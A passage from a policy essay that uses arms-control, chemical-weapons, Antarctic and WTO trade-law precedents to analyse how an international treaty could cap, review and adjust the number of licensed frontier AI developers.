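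The limit of one site lasted as long as the treaty, even though the Soviet Union broke another rule by building a large radar in a forbidden location near Krasnoyarsk, as it admitted in 1989. The treaty ended because the United States came to fear different threats. Finke notes that President George W. Bush justified withdrawal by citing the danger of missile attacks from terrorists and rogue states. The two rivals had agreed to the limit to deal with each other, and it didn't address threats from anyone else. Two AI powers that limited themselves to a couple of licensees each could face the same problem.

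The Chemical Weapons Convention applies an equal limit to far more countries. Each of its 193 parties may make the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, at a "single small-scale facility", for example to test gas masks and antidotes. The facility may not run continuously, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and a state may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. Negotiators chose a size large enough for defensive research but too small for an arsenal. They also allowed exceptions, including a second facility that makes up to ten kilograms a year for protective work, and laboratories that make smaller amounts for medicine or research.

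The parties could run 193 of these small-scale facilities, but the number of declared facilities of every kind has been around two dozen because few governments want one. States have little reason to resent the limit, since it applies equally and the chemicals have little commercial value. Frontier AI licences would be worth billions, so more states would use their allowance if they could afford to. The Convention's worst failures did not involve permitted facilities. International investigators found that Syrian forces carried out chemical attacks after Syria joined in 2013.

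Parties can change technical details of the Convention without a full amendment. A change takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. The parties used this procedure in 1999 to speed up shipments of tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, to laboratories that needed it for medical tests.

States can also agree on unequal allowances, but these cause more resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. An AI treaty that gave the United States five places and China three, to match their current industries, would invite the same complaint.

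### A date that closed the list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The deadline had already passed when countries signed the treaty in 1968, so no other country could qualify by testing a device quickly. A future deadline might have caused a rush of nuclear tests. For the same reason, an AI treaty that reserved licences for developers that had already trained a frontier model should probably use a date before the negotiations began.

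The NPT still recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without ever signing the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and tested its first bomb in 2006. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes text for a halt to frontier AI, says the NPT is generally credited with keeping the number lower than it might otherwise have been. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The treaty was not the only reason there were fewer, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that even a record this good would be enough for superintelligence, since a single system built outside a treaty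 could be catastrophic.

India has long called the division between the five and everyone else discriminatory. The five promised in return to negotiate towards disarmament and to let others share in peaceful nuclear technology, but many governments think they have not kept the promise on disarmament. Dozens of those governments have signed a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. Finke observes that no country with nuclear weapons has signed it.

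The Non-Proliferation Treaty's limit of five recognised nuclear-weapon states is almost impossible to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Governments instead made an exception for India, which is outside the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control nuclear exports, exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspection. This gave India much of what it wanted without making it the sixth recognised nuclear-weapon state. If an AI treaty had a closed list that left off a powerful country, governments would probably make a similar exception.

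### A test that left the list open

The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had all been doing research there. They became its consultative parties, which make the decisions. Any other country that joins can get the same status for as long as it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". Poland was the first to get it, in 1977. The number of consultative parties about doubled in the 1980s, and by 2025 there were 29 among the treaty's 58 members.

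The open test somewhat weakened complaints that the treaty was a rich countries' club. Malaysia led a campaign against it at the United Nations in the 1980s, but India, China and Brazil all gained consultative status in that decade, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. The members have also adjusted the test. They once expected an applicant to run its own research station, but in 1990 they accepted the Netherlands, which used a Polish one. Since 1998 an applicant must also have ratified an agreement on protecting the Antarctic environment.

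An applicant is admitted only if the existing consultative parties agree unanimously that it has met the test. As of 2025, they had not agreed on either Canada or Belarus. Canada has plenty of polar scientists, so the obstacle seems to be political. A frontier AI regime with published criteria could have the same weakness if the governments of existing licensees decided which applicants met them.

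The test also rewards activity, and some countries built stations in Antarctica partly to get a vote. This did little harm and produced some useful science. But if governments could earn a seat in an AI regime by training a frontier model, they would have a reason to train one. Belfield's rule on chip imports avoids this, because a government qualifies by regulating AI well rather than by building it.

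### Trade law on quotas

Most of these treaties limit weapons or dangerous materials. A frontier AI licensee would also sell services to millions of customers, and trade in services has its own treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article XVI, a government that has promised foreign companies access to a service market may not limit the number of suppliers unless it wrote an exception into its promise. The ban covers quotas, monopolies and "economic needs tests", in which officials decide whether the market has room for another supplier.

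Many WTO members have promised not to limit the number of suppliers of computer services, which probably include selling access to an AI model. A government might argue that this rule does not cover a cap on training, because training a model for one's own use is not a sale. But such a cap also limits who can sell a frontier model, as a complainant would point out. Even a total ban may count as a quota. In a case Antigua brought against the United States, the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2005 that a ban on online gambling was a limit of zero suppliers.

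Entry criteria are easier to defend, because a rule that every developer must reach a certain level of security does not limit the number of suppliers, however few can meet it. A separate article on domestic regulation requires governments to apply such rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Another requires them to treat companies from all WTO members equally. A treaty that gave three places to American companies and two to Chinese ones would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

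The general exceptions in the General Agreement on Trade in Services allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life or health, as long as a government does not use them to discriminate arbitrarily. In a dispute over its ban on online gambling, the United States persuaded the WTO's Appellate Body that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but still lost because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A government that capped foreign AI developers while making exceptions for its own would be vulnerable to the same argument.

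The security exceptions let a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations, including supplying the armed forces, controlling nuclear materials, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States says that each country decides for itself whether an exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, when it interpreted almost identical wording in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over goods in transit and held that a panel can judge whether there is an emergency. A cap meant to last for decades is hard to describe as a response to an emergency, although fear of an imminent and uncontrollable AI might qualify as one.

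States setting up a licensing regime could avoid the problem in several ways:

- The UN Security Council could make the cap compulsory, since the agreement also exempts action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.
- Three-quarters of WTO members could waive the rule, as members did in 2003 for trade restrictions on diamonds that finance wars.
- Each government could withdraw its promise on computer services, but it would have to offer compensation to the members that this hurt.
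- Governments could argue that places are limited by a physical shortage. In the 1990s, telecommunications negotiators accepted that a country may issue only as many mobile licences as its radio spectrum allows. A shortage of inspectors might be comparable, though nobody has tested the argument.

Trade law is more likely to shape a cap than to prevent one, partly because a government that loses a WTO case can often block the result by appealing to an appeals body that has not functioned since late 2019. Trade law would matter most if a large country stayed out of the AI treaty and wanted a defensible reason to ignore it.

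### What happens when the parties disagree

A limit that everyone accepts at first may still need to change. The table compares who must agree before a newcomer can join and what happens if they do not.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Result if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox laboratories | World Health Assembly | The same two laboratories keep the virus |
| Opium exports above five tons, since 1961 | UN Economic and Social Council | Parties may not buy from the newcomer |
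| Separate satellite systems, 1973 to 2001 | Nobody, after consultation | The newcomer can go ahead |
| Missile defence sites | Both countries | The limit stays until one of them withdraws |
| Nuclear-weapon states | Most parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states | The list stays closed |
| Antarctic consultative parties | All existing consultative parties | The applicant attends without a vote |

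In most of these arrangements, disagreement benefits the countries that already have a place, because nothing changes without a decision. The effect can be large even when few governments object. If each of 30 governments had an independent 5 percent chance of opposing a new place, the chance of unanimous approval would be 21 percent. With 190 governments it would be almost zero, whereas a three-quarters vote would be nearly certain to succeed with either number. These chances are invented, and real governments vote in groups, but the comparison shows how a unanimity rule can keep a cap in place when nearly every government wants to raise it.

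A treaty could reverse the default by having the cap lapse after a fixed term unless the parties renewed it, which would give excluded countries more bargaining power. Or the cap could rise by one every three years unless two-thirds of the parties voted to hold it. But a deadlock could then add licensees even when the evidence supported having fewer. If the parties think an extra developer would be very dangerous, they should keep the number fixed by default and give excluded countries something else, such as guaranteed access to models or a share of the profits.

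Raising a cap is also easier than lowering one. Existing licensees may dislike a new competitor, but they keep their licences, whereas lowering the cap means taking a licence away from someone. The United States and the Soviet Union easily reduced the number of missile defence sites they were allowed because they were not using the ones they gave up. Most of the laboratories that gave up smallpox virus had little use for it. A regime with six active licensees could not count on such an easy reduction, so states unsure about the number would do better to start low and leave room to add licences.

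MIRI's draft treaty makes its technical limits easier to change than its main text. An amendment to the main text needs the support of a third of the parties to be formally considered, and then all of them must accept it. The treaty's agency can tighten technical limits, such as the computing threshold, immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the 15-member executive council approves it. The draft also caps surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and a majority of the council can change that cap. A cap on licensees could go in an annex of this kind, with a larger majority required to raise it than to change the inspection limit.

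### A range with a cap and a floor

The treaties above set maximums or membership tests, but none sets a minimum. The number on the opium list could fall to zero without breaking any rule, and the United States went without a missile defence site for most of the ABM Treaty's life. Customers and governments would be much more exposed if the number of frontier AI licensees fell to one.

States could therefore agree on a range, say from three to six licensees. Within that range, the number would depend on how many applicants met the entry criteria. Each licence beyond the sixth would need a vote. If the number fell below three, the parties would have a fixed time, perhaps a year, to find another licensee. They might cut the licence fee, pay for an applicant's security, or fund a public laboratory. They should not lower the safety requirements, because a careless third licensee could be worse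 than having no third licensee.

A floor could also give licensees too much power. With three licensees and a floor of three, each could argue that the regulator had no right to close it down. The regulator should therefore be obliged to find a replacement within the time allowed, not to keep any particular company in business. It would help to have a reserve of developers that had already passed the security checks and worked just below the frontier. Without a reserve or money, the regulator could promise only to look for a replacement.

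A treaty could also set a minimum number of licensees for each country or group of allies, so that they were not all under one government. Each added condition would leave fewer ways to allocate the licences. If the cap were six and two groups were each guaranteed two licensees, only two places would remain for everyone else.

### Review and exit

The parties also need to decide when to revisit the number. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early. Finke assumes an AI agreement would limit computing power, and compares several "relaxation conditions", the events that would allow the parties to loosen a limit. The same conditions could apply to a cap on developers.

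A fixed date is the easiest to check and has the most precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Developers that expected the limit to end could also prepare in advance. Japan started designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty, and began building it in 1937, after the limits had expired. A company that expected a seventh licence in 2030 might likewise buy chips and recruit researchers in 2029.

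A condition based on progress in safety would fit the danger better, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke suggests asking a council of experts but notes that governments might disagree with them about which risks matter. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would be simpler. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose, and an accident-free period under strict limits would not show that looser limits were safe.

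Finke recommends an agreement that would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for loosening it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A cap on these terms would give states time to learn how well inspection worked with a few licensees before committing to a permanent rule. But a government that disliked the cap could wait out the term and refuse to extend it. Finke mentions a variation that requires only some of the parties to agree, which would make obstruction harder.

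MIRI proposes a review conference every three years, with no end date. The NPT's history suggests that such conferences are not enough to change the number of permitted holders. Its parties have met every five years since 1975 and extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but they have never changed the list of five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Three years may also be too long between reviews for AI. Scheduled reviews would be more useful if events such as the loss of a licensee, a theft, or the discovery of a secret project could also trigger one.

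Finally, states will want the right to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers studied. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could realistically reach the frontier. MIRI would require 12 months' notice and make a departing state hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Few powerful governments would obey that rule after deciding to leave, but it would give the other states a clear legal ground for responding.

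A notice period can save an agreement. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It left in 2003, although many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. During an AI treaty's notice period, the remaining parties could negotiate, strengthen their own security, or prepare to stop selling chips to the departing state.

The parties would also need to know what would happen to a departing country's licences. Suppose six licensees are divided equally between two countries and one country leaves. The number of licensees falls to three, while three experienced frontier developers carry on outside the rules. If the remaining parties gave the empty places to new applicants, the country could not return with its three licences unless the parties raised the cap to nine or took licences away from others. Under the opium rule, a country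 that gave up its place lost it permanently. An AI treaty could instead hold the places open for a year or two, so that the country could reclaim them if its government regretted leaving or a new government wanted to rejoin.
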